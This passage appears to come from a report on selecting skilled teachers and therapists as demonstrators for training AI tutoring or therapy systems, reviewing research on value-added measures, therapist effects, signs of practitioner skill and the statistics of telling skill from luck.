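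The gap between teachers is wider when researchers look beyond tests. C. Kirabo Jackson built an index of ninth-graders' absences, suspensions, grades and progress to the next grade, and estimated each teacher's value-added on it as he did for test scores. The two kinds of value-added were only weakly correlated (0.15). A teacher one standard deviation better on the index raised high-school graduation by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.1 points for a teacher one standard deviation better on test scores.

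Several teams have since done similar studies. Liu and Loeb looked at unexcused absences in a Californian district, and Gilraine and Pope used an index like Jackson's in primary grades. Rose, Schellenberg and Shem-Tov (2021), in *The Effects of Teacher Quality*, linked North Carolina's school records to arrest records. Backes, Cowan and colleagues (2024), in *How to Measure a Teacher*, studied Massachusetts and compared their results with the earlier ones. The last two columns of the table show how many percentage points the high-school graduation rate changes with a teacher one standard deviation better on each measure.

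| Study | Grades | Correlation of the two measures | Better on tests | Better on non-test measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jackson | 9 | 0.15 | 0.1 | 1.5 |
| Liu and Loeb | 7–11 | 0.08–0.12 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Gilraine and Pope | 3–5 | 0.21 | 0.12 | 0.83 |
| Rose and colleagues | 4–8 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.20 |
| Backes and colleagues | 7, 8 and 10 | 0.10 | 0.0 | 0.5 |

Rose and colleagues also found that a teacher's effect on test scores was unrelated to whether students were later arrested, but that teachers who improved attendance and reduced suspensions also reduced later arrests.

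If the correlation is 0.10 and both measures are normally distributed, about 13% of the teachers in the top tenth at raising test scores are also in the top tenth at keeping students in school, compared with 10% by chance. The true overlap is probably somewhat greater, because noise in the estimates lowers the measured correlation. Even so, a developer who kept only recordings of the best teachers by test scores would get a group not far from average at keeping students in school.

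Grades are a weak point in these indexes because a lenient marker could score well without helping students. When Backes and colleagues removed grades to check for this, teachers who did well on the remaining measures still raised college enrolment, by 1.4 points compared with 1.1 for the full index.

Teachers who raise test scores also improve some later outcomes, so it would be too strong to conclude that tests identify the wrong teachers. In Massachusetts, these teachers had no clear effect on whether students went to college, but they raised the share going to selective colleges by 0.4 points, while teachers who improved the non-test index did not. A Los Angeles study found that both kinds of teacher reduced dropping out by similar amounts. The estimates also depend on the method. When Backes and colleagues switched to the staff-change design used in New York, the estimated effect on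 college enrolment was 0.8 points for test scores and 0.5 for the non-test index, with margins of error too wide to tell which was larger.

*Alternative Measures of Teachers’ Value Added* (Education Research Report, 2024) describes a study that favours tests more clearly, using high schools that assign teachers to classes by lot. Teachers' effects on test scores predicted long-term outcomes as well as a measure based on students' later university careers did. Their effects on behaviour were unrelated to either measure. However, the study's outcomes all concerned university, whereas in American research non-test measures have the clearest advantage in predicting whether students finish school and stay out of trouble. Tests may therefore be a reasonable guide to academic success but a poor one to other outcomes.

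### Attendance in English primary schools

Evidence from England on these questions is recent and much more limited. In 2026, FFT Education Datalab reported on almost 300 primary teachers and about 8,000 pupils in 29 schools. Teachers who raised mathematics scores tended to raise reading scores as well. Their effects on attendance were mostly very close to zero and had no clear relation to their effects on mathematics.

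The link between the two subjects may look stronger than it is, since a class having a good year is likely to do better in both. The result for attendance is plausible for young children, whose parents largely decide whether they go to school. NCTQ, an American organisation that studies teacher policy, makes a similar point to explain why one study of attendance looked at unexcused absences in middle and high school. The attendance result doesn't contradict the American results for teenagers. All 29 schools belonged to two academy trusts, so the finding may not hold for England as a whole.

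### Different teachers for different students

A single value-added figure also doesn't show which students a teacher helps most. Ahn and colleagues let each teacher's effect vary with the student's earlier score, gender, race, poverty and command of English. Because these teachers taught mixed classes, the researchers could see which students in the same room gained most.

The match between teacher and student accounted for 12% of the variance in value-added in mathematics and 27% in reading. For an average teacher, the difference between a well-matched and a poorly matched student was more than 0.1 standard deviations, as much as the gap between an average English teacher and a good one in New York. About three quarters of the matching effect came from the student's earlier score, and race and gender mattered far less.

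Which teacher students had mattered more for weaker students. In reading, the standard deviation between teachers was 0.171 for students one standard deviation below average and 0.128 for those one standard deviation above. Saxon and Barkham found the same pattern in therapy, where the choice of therapist mattered more for the most distressed patients.

A teacher may also rank low because they are poorly matched to their students. Ahn and colleagues calculated that 29% of the reading teachers in the bottom 5% would leave that group if they taught a better-suited class in their own school, and 60% would if they could move anywhere in the district. These figures could be wrong if students sort themselves among teachers in ways the data miss, for instance if motivated students who are struggling seek out a teacher known for helping struggling students.

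In an article for the education magazine Kappan, the Massachusetts researchers also report that low-achieving students were more likely to graduate and go to college after having a teacher with high non-test value-added. High achievers were more likely to reach a selective college after having a teacher who raised test scores. The developer of a tutoring system for both groups may need different demonstrators for each, and may have to record which kind of student each lesson was meant for.

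### How the evidence compares with that on therapists

A teacher one standard deviation better than average raises scores by 0.10 to 0.24 standard deviations, and a therapist that much better improves outcomes by about 0.22. These figures don't show that teachers differ less than therapists, because the units are different. Researchers usually compare therapists against the variation that remains after adjusting for severity at intake, whereas they compare teachers against all the variation in scores, most of which was there before the school year began.

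Ahn and colleagues' data allow a fairer comparison with therapists. After they removed the variation predicted by students' earlier scores and circumstances, a constant effect for each teacher explained 13% of what remained in mathematics and just under 5% in reading. Chance events in a class inflate these figures a little. Teachers seem to differ about as much in their reading results as therapists do in ordinary talking therapy, and probably more in mathematics.

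The evidence on teachers is far stronger. Saxon and Barkham studied 119 therapists, and even the Danish registry covered only 657 practitioners. Both relied on patients' own reports of symptoms or pain, and the records stopped at the end of treatment or after three months. The New York researchers could use tax records to follow a student from age ten to 28, and a student's wish to please a former teacher would not bias those records. Kane and colleagues also tested their estimates on new, randomly assigned students, while Saxon and Barkham compared their groups of therapists on the same patients they had used to form the groups.

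A symptom questionnaire is a fairly direct measure of the distress that therapy is supposed to relieve, whereas a reading test is a proxy for the much wider set of things parents want from a school. Teachers who improve one of those things often don't improve another. The same may be true of therapists. Saxon and Barkham ranked therapists on a single total score, so their ranking doesn't show whether those who best relieved symptoms also got patients back to work.

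## Choosing by experience, credentials, reputation or observed skill

Client outcomes take years to collect, and many developers will not have them. They could instead choose demonstrators by years of practice, qualifications, reputation among colleagues, or performance while an expert watches. Even a good sign of ability will correlate only weakly with outcomes, because practitioners account for so little of the variation in them. If therapists account for 5% of that variation, a perfect measure of therapist ability would have a correlation of only √0.05, or 0.22, with individual patients' outcomes. A correlation of 0.10 would therefore be nearly half the maximum possible.

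### Therapists' years of practice

In one of the first meta-analyses of psychotherapy, Smith and Glass found a correlation of zero between therapists' years of experience and their patients' outcomes. *On the relationship between therapist experience and psychotherapy outcome* points out that such reviews compare therapists across many studies, so beginners and experienced therapists may have seen quite different patients. Most of the therapists also fell within a narrow range of experience.

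Comparisons within one data set have usually given the same result. Feliciano and colleagues describe a study of 71 therapists and 6,499 clients in which neither experience nor type of training helped predict outcomes. But experienced therapists differ from beginners in other ways too. For example, they trained in another era, and some of their weaker classmates may have left the profession.

Goldberg, Rousmaniere and colleagues avoided this problem in *Do Psychotherapists Improve With Time and Experience?* (2016) by following the same therapists over time. They used records from the counseling center of a large American university, covering 170 therapists and 6,591 patients. The average therapist had almost five years of data, and one had nearly 18. Patients filled in a 45-item questionnaire before every session, and the center assigned patients to therapists mainly by availability.

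The average patient improved by 0.94 standard deviations. With each additional year of a therapist's experience, that improvement shrank by 0.012, or about one fewer success per 148 patients. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' initial severity, treatment length, caseload size and how long therapists had practised before the records began. Therapists could see their patients' scores throughout, so a lack of information can't explain the decline.

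A loss of 0.012 a year is far too small for any patient to notice. Over ten years, though, it would add up to 0.12, roughly the gap between an average therapist at this center and one a standard deviation better. That gap is small because the center's therapists differed little from one another, accounting for only about 1% of the variation in outcomes. A developer who picked the longest-serving therapists there would, if anything, have ended up with slightly below-average ones.

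Some therapists did improve. Goldberg and colleagues fitted a separate trend line for each therapist, and 67 of the 170 lines (39%) sloped upward. This probably overstates how many improved, because half of the therapists had 19 patients or fewer and their individual trends are mostly noise. In their main model, which accounts for this noise, the estimated standard deviation of therapists' true yearly change is about 0.017. If those changes follow a normal distribution, only about a quarter of the therapists were improving, and few of them by much.

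Experience did have one small benefit. The odds of a patient leaving after the first or second session fell by about 2% for each year of the therapist's experience.

Germer, Weyrich and colleagues (2022), in *Does Practice Really Make Perfect?*, repeated the study at a German university clinic with 241 therapists and 3,432 patients. Therapists' experience, measured in years or patients treated, was largely unrelated to patients' symptoms, remission or early departure from treatment. However, they found preliminary signs that therapists reach the same results in fewer sessions as they gain experience. If further research confirms this, experienced therapists would be better models for an AI meant to give short courses of treatment.

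### Evidence that experience helps

Several other studies link experience to better outcomes. Goldberg and colleagues cite a 1995 meta-analysis by Stein and Lambert, which found that more experienced therapists had modestly better outcomes and fewer dropouts. Tschuschke (2014) compared eight kinds of therapy and found that patients of more experienced therapists responded better. *The Effectiveness of Psychological Interventions Delivered in Routine Practice*, a more recent meta-analysis, found that depressed patients improved more in samples treated by qualified staff than in samples treated only by trainees, but it found no such difference for anxiety.

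Much of this evidence compares trainees with qualified professionals, and such a gap could exist even if therapists stopped improving once they qualified. The comparison in routine practice is also between services, and a clinic staffed entirely by trainees may differ from others in its patients and funding.

The most recent positive result is from a 2026 study by Saadet Zumbul and Dennis Kivlighan, which the psychologist Daryl Chow describes on his Substack. The study covered 45 doctoral trainees who gave 192 clients psychodynamic therapy, averaging 60 sessions. The trainees had weekly individual supervision and fortnightly group supervision, and their supervisors reviewed session recordings. The more hours trainees had spent with clients, the less distressed their clients were (an effect of 0.31 standard deviations). The link was stronger for clients who started out more distressed.

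However, the link was no stronger with a trainee's later clients than with earlier ones. Chow infers that the trainees learned to help each particular client without getting better at therapy in general, and he suspects that close supervision helped more than experience did. A simpler explanation for part of the link may be that clients improve over a year or more of therapy while their trainee's hours add up. Either way, a developer wants skills that carry over to new clients, and this study found no sign of them.

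Where a programme supplies most of the content, beginners seem to do as well as experienced practitioners. *Therapist Experience and Knowledge Acquisition in Internet-Delivered CBT for Social Anxiety Disorder* reports a trial with 102 participants. Average scores on a social anxiety scale fell from 68 to 42 after treatment for participants with an experienced therapist, and from 68 to 45 for those with an inexperienced one. A year later, both groups averaged 41.

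### Therapists' credentials

The largest direct test of credentials is SUMMIT, a trial in the United States and Canada. Earlier trials had shown that nurses and midwives could learn to give mental health care, but most had compared their care with no treatment. In *Task-sharing and telemedicine delivery of psychotherapy to treat perinatal depression*, Singla, Silver and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 1,230 pregnant women and new mothers to a specialist or to a nonspecialist who had no specialised degree and had never delivered mental health care. Specialists and nonspecialists both gave behavioural activation, a short therapy that helps people return to rewarding activities. Beforehand, 61% of the women said they would prefer a specialist, and fewer than 2% a nonspecialist.

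This was a *non-inferiority* trial, which tests whether one option is worse than another by more than an amount fixed in advance. Singla and colleagues set that margin at 0.89 points on a 30-point depression scale. Women in both groups started at just under 16 points. After three months the nonspecialists' patients averaged 9.27 and the specialists' patients 8.91, a difference of 0.36. The upper end of the 95% interval for the difference was 0.86, just inside the margin. The result for anxiety was similar.

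The estimate slightly favours the specialists, so passing the test doesn't prove that the two groups were equally good, but the possible advantage is small. The published intervals imply that patients' scores had a standard deviation of about 5 points, which puts the specialists' lead at about 0.07 standard deviations and probably no more than 0.17. In ordinary talking therapy, patients whose therapist is one standard deviation better than average do 0.22 standard deviations better than patients of an average therapist.

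For a developer, the trial's more important limit is that everyone followed the same manual and patients attended only about six sessions. A specialist's years of training may matter more when a patient's problem doesn't fit the manual, or when there is no manual. SUMMIT gives good grounds for ignoring credentials when choosing demonstrators for a brief, scripted treatment, but it doesn't show whether they matter in open-ended therapy.

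Evidence on other patients is less direct. Grainger, Thompson and colleagues (2022) reviewed trials of treatment for children and young people with post-traumatic stress disorder. According to a summary by National Elf Service, a website that explains health research, outcomes differed between trials that used clinical psychologists or psychiatrists and trials that used other professionals (p = 0.044). The difference disappeared when the researchers left out trials with passive control groups, such as waiting lists. Therapists' level of education was not linked to outcomes.

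### Teachers' experience, degrees and licences

Experience is a better guide to effectiveness among teachers, at least early in their careers. Bacher-Hicks, Chin and colleagues reviewed earlier research on teachers' backgrounds in *Explaining Teacher Effects on Achievement Using Commonly Found Teacher-Level Predictors*. Experience was the only background characteristic consistently associated with higher student achievement, and the largest gains came in the first few years.

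Economists disagree about whether teachers keep improving after their early years. A teacher who works without a break gains one year of experience every calendar year, so it is hard to tell whether the teacher is improving or the tests and curriculum are changing. To separate the two, researchers must assume something, such as that teachers stop improving after a certain point. Many studies that made such assumptions found little growth after the early years. John Papay and Matthew Kraft argued in 2015 that these assumptions can hide later growth, and they found continued improvement using a different method. Both sides agree that teachers improve fastest early on. A developer therefore has good grounds to pass over teachers in their first year or two, but much weaker grounds to prefer 20 years of experience to ten.

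Degrees and licences are less useful. Studies of master's degrees, certification and university mathematics courses have had mixed results. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues cite research in which easily recorded facts such as experience and education together explained less than 5% of the differences between teachers. RAND's *Teachers Matter*, a research summary for general readers, concludes that no one can reliably identify effective teachers from where they studied, whether they hold a licence or how long they have taught.

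### Reputation and self-assessment

Colleagues might know things that a CV leaves out. Researchers who study "master therapists" often find them by asking other therapists for names. For example, in 1999 Len Jennings and Thomas Skovholt interviewed ten therapists nominated by their peers and described what they had in common. They did not measure whether the nominees' patients did better than other therapists' patients, so we don't know whether the nominees were more effective. Peers may be poor judges of effectiveness because therapy is private. They mostly see how a therapist talks about cases, teaches or writes, and few have seen the therapist's results.

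Therapists are poor judges of their own results. Goldberg and colleagues cite work showing that therapists overestimate their effectiveness and often fail to notice when a patient is getting worse. In one survey they cite, by Walfish and colleagues, a quarter of mental health professionals placed themselves in the top tenth of their profession, and none thought they were below average. In a much larger study of more than 4,000 therapists, most felt they had developed over their careers, and those with 15 or more years of practice were more likely than less experienced therapists to feel their work was effective. But in Goldberg and colleagues' own study, patients' outcomes did not improve as their therapists gained experience, though those therapists worked in a single university center and may not be typical.

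Confidence may even predict worse results. Heinonen and Nissen-Lie, in *The professional and personal characteristics of effective psychotherapists*, reviewed 31 studies published between 2000 and 2018. In one Norwegian study, therapists who rated themselves highly on advanced skills, such as using their own emotional reactions to a patient, had worse results with the most distressed patients. Therapists who often felt unsure how best to help had better results. A later study of trainees found the opposite, with self-doubt predicting worse outcomes. Self-doubt may be useful once a therapist knows the job but harmful before then. A developer can learn almost nothing about therapists' skill from their own opinion of it, because the same opinion can go with better or worse results.

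### Rating recorded sessions

A developer who has transcripts or recordings of therapy sessions can ask experts to rate them for adherence, competence or integrity. *Adherence* is how closely a therapist follows the methods of a given therapy, and *competence* is how skilfully they carry out those methods. *Integrity* combines the two and also requires that the therapist avoid methods from other therapies, although researchers use the term inconsistently.

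*Associations between treatment adherence-competence-integrity (ACI) and adult psychotherapy outcomes* (Power, Noble and colleagues, 2022) pooled 62 studies in which trained raters judged recordings or transcripts. It separated studies that accounted for which therapist treated each patient from those that did not. The table shows the correlation of each rating with patients' outcomes, with 95% intervals in brackets.

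| Rating | Studies that ignored the therapist | Studies that accounted for the therapist |
|---|---|---|
| Adherence | 0.06 (−0.03 to 0.16) | 0.04 (−0.18 to 0.25) |
| Competence | 0.17 (0.07 to 0.26) | 0.03 (−0.15 to 0.21) |
| Integrity | 0.15 (0.06 to 0.23) | 0.23 (0.01 to 0.43) |

Adherence has little or no value as a sign of quality. In SUMMIT, Singla and colleagues also found no link between adherence and patient outcomes, although the nonspecialists followed the manual more faithfully than the specialists. Tschuschke's study suggests one reason. Across the eight therapies, only 4% to 28% of what therapists did was specific to the therapy they were meant to give, while 50% to 73% was common to most therapies. A model trained on those sessions would mainly learn the common part, which adherence ratings don't assess.

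The competence figures are harder to interpret. A correlation of 0.17 is high, given that even a perfect measure of a therapist's ability might reach only 0.22. It falls to 0.03 in studies that account for the therapist, perhaps because raters were responding to a general personal quality, such as warmth, rather than technique. A developer could still use such a rating, since the aim is to find the better therapists, whatever makes them better. The lower figure also comes from only 517 patients, and its interval includes 0.17, so the difference between the two sets of studies may be due to chance.

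Timing could also have inflated the correlation. When a study had ratings from several points in treatment, Power and colleagues used those closest to the end. By then some patients are already much better, which makes their therapists look skilful. On the other hand, most of the data came from clinical trials or trainees, and Power and colleagues argue that competence may vary more, and so matter more, in ordinary practice.

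Competence ratings correlated most strongly with outcomes in cognitive therapy and in the treatment of anxiety and depression. The correlation was negative in emotion-focused therapy, but those studies mostly concerned trauma, so the cause could be the patients' problems rather than the therapy. Integrity has the most consistent results of the three, but they come from only seven samples in total. Expert review is therefore a reasonable way to choose demonstrators of cognitive behavioural therapy, and it can also catch manipulative or unsafe replies that outcome scores would not reveal.

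Watching teachers has worked less well for identifying effective ones than one might expect. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues studied 283 fourth and fifth grade mathematics teachers. They filmed up to three lessons a year from each teacher, surveyed the teachers about their background, effort and confidence, tested their knowledge of mathematics, and asked them to predict how many of their students would get particular questions right. Trained raters scored the lessons for classroom organisation, support for students, mathematical errors and ambitious teaching.

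Of the 22 measures in the study, the measures of instruction explained the least about which teachers raised scores, even after the researchers corrected for measurement error. Facts about the teachers explained more. The researchers asked for typical lessons, but the teachers chose which days to film, and some may have filmed their best lessons. The finding is still a problem for a developer who wants to train an AI on recordings, because it suggests that what makes a teacher effective may be hard to see in any single lesson.

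### Tests of interpersonal skill

Session ratings depend partly on the patient, since a friendly patient makes almost any therapist look good. Anderson and colleagues' test of *facilitative interpersonal skills* avoids this problem by showing every therapist the same video clips of simulated patients behaving in difficult ways. The therapists respond to each clip as they would in a session, and observers rate the responses for qualities such as warmth, empathy, hopefulness, verbal fluency, persuasiveness and the ability to repair a strained relationship.

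Heinonen and Nissen-Lie describe three studies that used the test. The first, from 2009, covered 25 experienced therapists who had treated 1,141 clients, and the therapists with higher scores had better results. They took the test after most of the outcomes had been recorded, so success with clients could have made some of them more skilful or confident.

The second study ruled that out by testing trainees more than a year before they began clinical work. Trainees with higher scores later achieved larger reductions in their patients' symptoms. The advantage appeared in therapies of 4, 8 and 12 sessions, but was weaker at 16 sessions and absent at 20.

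For the third study, Anderson's team ran an experiment with doctoral students who had high or low scores. Some were training as therapists and others were studying subjects such as biology, chemistry and history. The team randomly assigned patients to the students for up to seven sessions. Patients of the high scorers did better, whether or not the student had trained in therapy. Because patients were randomly assigned, this is the best evidence that interpersonal skill, rather than easier patients, produces better results.

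A German team led by Schöttke had similar success with a different test. Trainees watched a provocative clip of a therapy session, then discussed it as a group while observers rated how they treated one another. Higher ratings predicted better outcomes in both cognitive behavioural and psychodynamic therapy. When the same researchers assessed trainees' interpersonal abilities in an interview, the results did not predict outcomes. Questionnaires on which therapists rated their own social skills also failed to predict outcomes in two of Anderson's three studies. A test apparently has to make people use the skill under pressure, because describing it is too easy.

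Lingiardi et al. (2018) reviewed 30 studies of psychodynamic therapy and reached a compatible conclusion. Among the personal characteristics reviewed, therapists' interpersonal skills had the strongest evidence of a direct effect on outcome.

These tests still need larger trials. With only 25 therapists, the margin of error on a correlation is about 0.4 in either direction, so the first study could not show how strong the link is. It is also puzzling that the advantage fades in longer treatments, because the differences between therapists seem to grow with the length of therapy. Perhaps interpersonal skill helps patients improve sooner, while other abilities determine how much they improve overall. If so, the test would be a good way to choose demonstrators for a system that provides short courses of therapy, but a poor way to choose them for one that treats people for a year.

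A high mark for persuasiveness could reflect manipulation as easily as honest argument, so a developer who selects on the total score should check that the top scorers' replies would still persuade a patient who fully understood them.

### Ranking the signs

Performance tests of interpersonal skill are the best guide for choosing therapists, because they are the only sign considered here that has both predicted outcomes in advance and held up when researchers assigned patients at random. Expert ratings of competence come second, with better support in cognitive therapy than elsewhere. Experience is third, since it may separate trainees from qualified staff but does little to rank the qualified. Credentials and adherence to a manual are weaker still, and self-assessment is last because it can point in the wrong direction. Peer nomination can't be ranked until someone compares nominees' results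 with those of other therapists. For teachers, the first years of experience and tests of subject knowledge are better guides than degrees, licences or ratings of a few filmed lessons.

Suppose therapists' abilities follow a normal distribution and a developer keeps the top tenth of a large pool. If the developer knew every therapist's true ability, the chosen group would average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. If the therapist effect is 5% and an average therapist's recovery rate is 60%, the group's rate would be about 74%. Choosing by an imperfect sign gives a fraction of that gain equal to the sign's correlation with true ability. If credentials have a correlation near zero, choosing by them leaves the rate at about 60%, which is about 14 fewer recoveries per hundred patients than perfect knowledge would give. No real method would achieve all 14, but choosing by a sign with a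 correlation of 0.45 would add six or seven.

For mathematics teachers in New York, the same calculation gives a gain of 0.25 standard deviations in students' scores if teachers' true effects are known perfectly. Selecting on background facts that explain 5% of the differences between teachers, and so have a correlation of 0.22 with their true effects, would gain about 0.05. Bacher-Hicks and colleagues report that more detailed surveys, which cover traits such as subject knowledge and confidence, have explained about a fifth of the differences at best. Selecting on those would gain 0.11.

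Hiring on credentials alone also shrinks the pool of candidates. A developer who required a clinical degree would have rejected the chemistry and history students whose patients did well in Anderson's experiment, and would have hired low-scoring trainee therapists once they qualified.

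## Choosing by client outcomes and telling skill from luck

A developer who has outcome records can rank practitioners by how their clients fared instead of relying on indirect signs of skill. But every such record reflects both skill and luck, and the practitioners at the very top of a ranking have usually been lucky as well as skilled.

### The supershrinks

Ricks's two therapists illustrate the problem. If all 28 of their adolescent patients had faced the same risk of schizophrenia whoever treated them, chance would produce a split as uneven as 4 of 15 against 11 of 13 about three times in a thousand. That would be strong evidence if the two therapists had been picked in advance. But anyone who notices therapists because of their results is in effect searching all possible pairs. Among 25 therapists there are 300 pairs, and chance would produce about one such split.

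Johns and colleagues relay details that make a real difference between the two therapists plausible. The "supershrink" put in more effort, supported the patients' independence, drew on help outside therapy and got on better with the patients' parents. The other therapist became depressed and had little energy for the most disturbed cases.

*Waiting for supershrink* (Okiishi, Lambert and colleagues, 2003) studied 1,841 clients of 91 therapists at a university counselling centre. Clients of the fastest therapists improved at ten times the average rate, while clients of the slowest got worse on average. According to *Introducing the Super Shrink* (Jarrett, 2004), a client who saw one of the top three therapists could expect to feel dramatically better within a few weeks, while a client who saw one of the bottom three could expect to feel the same or worse after three times as much treatment.

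These therapists had only about 20 clients each on average, or 33 by Jarrett's count of 56 therapists. The top three and bottom three therapists on a long list are also especially likely to have had good or bad luck. The "ten times" figure depends on the average too, since modest differences become large ratios when the average client improves slowly. *Therapist Effects in Outpatient Psychotherapy*, by Lutz, Leon and colleagues, found a much narrower range among 60 therapists whose 1,198 patients all started with unusually severe symptoms. The best therapist's patients improved 1.7 times as fast as the average, and no therapist's patients got worse on average.

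The differences between therapists at the counselling centre were probably not all luck. Okiishi, Lambert and colleagues (2006), in *An analysis of therapist treatment effects*, again found significant variation, this time with over 5,000 clients and 71 therapists, or about 70 clients each. The size of the gap between the most and least effective therapists remains in doubt.

Another well-known figure comes from *Identifying Highly Effective Psychotherapists in a Managed Care Environment* (Brown, Lambert and colleagues, 2005), a study of 281 therapists who treated patients of an American company that managed mental health benefits. Brown and colleagues ranked the therapists by the outcomes of patients who began treatment between 1999 and 2002 and labelled the top quarter "highly effective". Those 71 therapists' patients had improved more than three times as much as the other therapists' patients.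 This compares the top quarter with everyone else, although Johns and colleagues describe it as a gap between the most and least effective therapists.

The researchers measured the threefold gap on the same patients they used to pick the top therapists. Among patients who began treatment in 2003 or early 2004, the same 71 therapists achieved 53% more improvement than the rest. That advantage is useful, but much smaller than the threefold gap would lead a developer to expect.

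### Estimating one practitioner's effect

A fair estimate of a practitioner's effectiveness first accounts for *case mix*, the differences between practitioners in the clients they see. Suppose patients who start at 80 on a symptom scale usually finish at 60, and patients who start at 60 usually finish at 50. Therapist A's patients go from 80 to 62, and therapist B's go from 60 to 48. A's patients improved by 18 points and B's by 12, but A's finished 2 points worse than expected and B's finished 2 points better. A developer should therefore rank therapists by the gap between expected and actual final scores rather than by raw improvement.

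Brown and colleagues calculated expected scores in this way. Patients' starting scores accounted for about 49% of the variation in their final scores, while age, sex and diagnosis together added only 2%. The company's records left out many other differences between patients, and those may still matter.

Leaving medication out of a comparison of therapists can distort the results considerably. *Estimating Variability in Outcomes Attributable to Therapists* (Wampold and Brown, 2005) used data from the same company, with suitable pharmacy records for 1,669 patients. After adjustment for starting scores, patients who took psychiatric drugs alongside therapy finished 2.6 points better than the others. The standard deviation between therapists was 2.9 points. If the drugs caused that difference, a therapist whose patients all took them would look almost one standard deviation better than an equally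 skilled colleague whose patients took none.

A developer can also adjust for too much. The number of sessions a client attends depends partly on the therapist, so adjusting for it can remove some of the skill the developer is looking for. The safest factors to adjust for are those settled before the therapist and client met.

Clients who drop out often have no final score, and a ranking that ignores them rewards therapists who lose the clients they are failing to help. Janse, Geurtzen and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling the Therapist Effect*, studied 68 therapists and 5,582 clients at a Dutch brief-therapy service. The share of clients without a usable before-and-after comparison ranged from 15% to 61% across therapists.

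The ranking of therapists can depend on what a developer assumes about clients who drop out. Suppose therapist A loses a third of clients and the rest improve by 0.90 standard deviations, while therapist B loses a tenth and the rest improve by 0.80. If dropouts don't improve at all, B ranks higher, averaging 0.72 across all clients to A's 0.60. If dropouts improve by 0.56, as Janse and colleagues found for those they could measure, A ranks slightly higher, averaging 0.79 to B's 0.78. A therapist who ranks high under only one of these assumptions is a risky choice.

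The last step is *shrinkage*, the same pull toward the average that value-added estimates for teachers include. Let the standard deviation of patient outcomes be 1 and let *r* be the therapist effect. The variance between therapists is then *r*, and the variance among one therapist's patients is 1 − *r*. Averaging over *n* patients divides that second variance by *n*. Statisticians use the term *reliability* for the share of the variation in therapists' averages that reflects real differences between them:

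reliability = r / (r + (1 − r)/n) = nr / (1 + (n − 1)r)

The best estimate of a therapist's true effect is the therapist's average multiplied by its reliability. Suppose one therapist's 10 patients finished 0.50 standard deviations better than expected on average, and another's 100 patients finished 0.30 better. With a therapist effect of 5%, the shrunken estimates are 0.17 and 0.25, so the second therapist is the better choice. Without shrinkage, therapists with few patients tend to fill both the top and the bottom of a ranking, because averages from small samples vary more.

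### How many clients are enough

The table shows the reliability of a therapist's average for the range of therapist effects found in different kinds of care.

| Therapist effect | 10 patients | 30 patients | 100 patients | Patients needed for 0.80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% (ordinary talking therapy) | 0.34 | 0.61 | 0.84 | 76 |
| 1.5% (brief support in a fixed programme) | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.60 | about 260 |
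| 0.7% (Danish exercise programme) | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.41 | about 570 |

Few studies have had caseloads that large. According to Johns and colleagues, only two of the 46 studies in Baldwin and Imel's review averaged more than 30 patients per therapist. A study can have enough patients to show that therapists differ but too few to show which ones are good. *Reliability of Therapist Effects in Practice-Based Psychotherapy Research* (Schiefele, Lutz and Barkham, 2016) used records of 48,648 patients to work out the sample sizes needed to measure the therapist effect. Johns and colleagues cite its recommendation of 1,200 patients. If those patients are divided among 100 therapists, each therapist has 12, and the estimate of any one therapist's effectiveness has a reliability of only 0.39, even when the therapist effect is 5%.

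For teachers, the number of classes matters as well as the number of students. A larger class doesn't average out luck that affects everyone in it, such as noise on test day. Suppose the standard deviation is 0.14 between teachers, 0.10 for classwide luck, and 0.50 between students in the same class. One class of 50 gives a reliability of 0.57, while two classes of 25 give 0.66. A developer should prefer a teacher with several years of results to one with a single large class.

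Measuring outcomes across more clients reduces the effect of luck but doesn't correct unfair comparisons. If a clinic always sends its easier clients to the same therapist, and its records don't show which clients were easier, data from more clients will only make that therapist's false advantage look more certain.

### What the top tenth is worth

Suppose a developer has records of 30 patients for each therapist and keeps the top tenth of therapists. With a therapist effect of 5%, therapists' averages have a standard deviation of √(0.05 + 0.95/30), or 0.29. The top tenth are on average 1.75 of these standard deviations above the mean, so they look 0.50 patient standard deviations better than average. Multiplying by the reliability of 0.61 gives a true advantage of about 0.31.

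Therapists reached the top tenth partly through skill and partly through luck, and the luck will not carry over to their next patients, an effect called *regression to the mean*. With a therapist effect of 1.5%, the chosen therapists look 0.38 better but are actually about 0.12 better.

When caseloads are small, the top-ranked therapists look better but are actually worse than when caseloads are large. With 10 patients each and a therapist effect of 5%, the top tenth would look 0.67 better than average but would truly be 0.23 better. With 100 patients each, they would look 0.43 better but would truly be 0.36 better. A developer who compares two pools of therapists by how good their top therapists look could easily choose the pool whose top therapists are worse.

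Even so, outcomes are much more informative than credentials. If the average therapist's recovery rate is 60%, choosing the tenth of therapists with the best outcomes over 30 patients each would raise the expected rate to about 71%, close to the 74% that perfect knowledge of ability would give. Outcomes from only about five patients per therapist are as informative as a sign of quality that has a correlation of 0.45 with true ability. With a therapist effect of 1.5%, matching that sign takes about 17 patients per therapist.

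These calculations assume that the records are fair and that therapists' abilities don't change. The only way to check is to see how the selected therapists do with new clients.

### Whether the best stay best

Brown and colleagues' results fit this pattern. After adjustment for case mix, their top quarter outperformed the other therapists by 5.9 points on the patients used to choose them and by 2.8 points on later patients, so about 47% of the lead remained. The therapists had averaged 26.5 patients in the first period. With that many patients and a therapist effect of 5%, the formula predicts that 58% of the lead would remain. A therapist effect of about 3% would fit the result better, though changes in the therapists themselves could also explain the difference.

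Part of the lead that remained may not reflect skill. Therapists sent in the questionnaires themselves, and Brown and colleagues couldn't rule out that some did so mainly for patients who were doing well. A therapist with that habit would look good in both periods, because testing on later patients removes luck but not a bias that continues into the second period.

Wampold and Brown split each therapist's patients into an earlier and a later half, ranked therapists on the earlier half, and compared the best and worst quarters on the later half. Among 73 therapists with at least nine patients in each half, 35% of the best quarter's later patients reliably improved, compared with 22% of the worst quarter's. Average improvement was 0.47 standard deviations for the best quarter and 0.20 for the worst. Including therapists with as few as three patients in each half narrowed the gap in reliable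 improvement to 32% versus 25%.

After adjustment for starting scores, the gap between the later patients of the best and worst quarters of therapists was 4.1 points. Wampold and Brown's estimates of how much therapists and patients varied imply a gap of about 4.3 points when therapists are ranked by the outcomes of nine earlier patients each, and about 7.4 points if they could be ranked by true ability.

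Kraus, Bentley and colleagues (2016) had more clients per therapist in *Predicting therapist effectiveness from their own practice-based evidence*. They classified 59 therapists by the outcomes of their first 30 clients and checked the classification against the next 30. Therapists they had rated "exceptional" were significantly more likely than others to remain above average.

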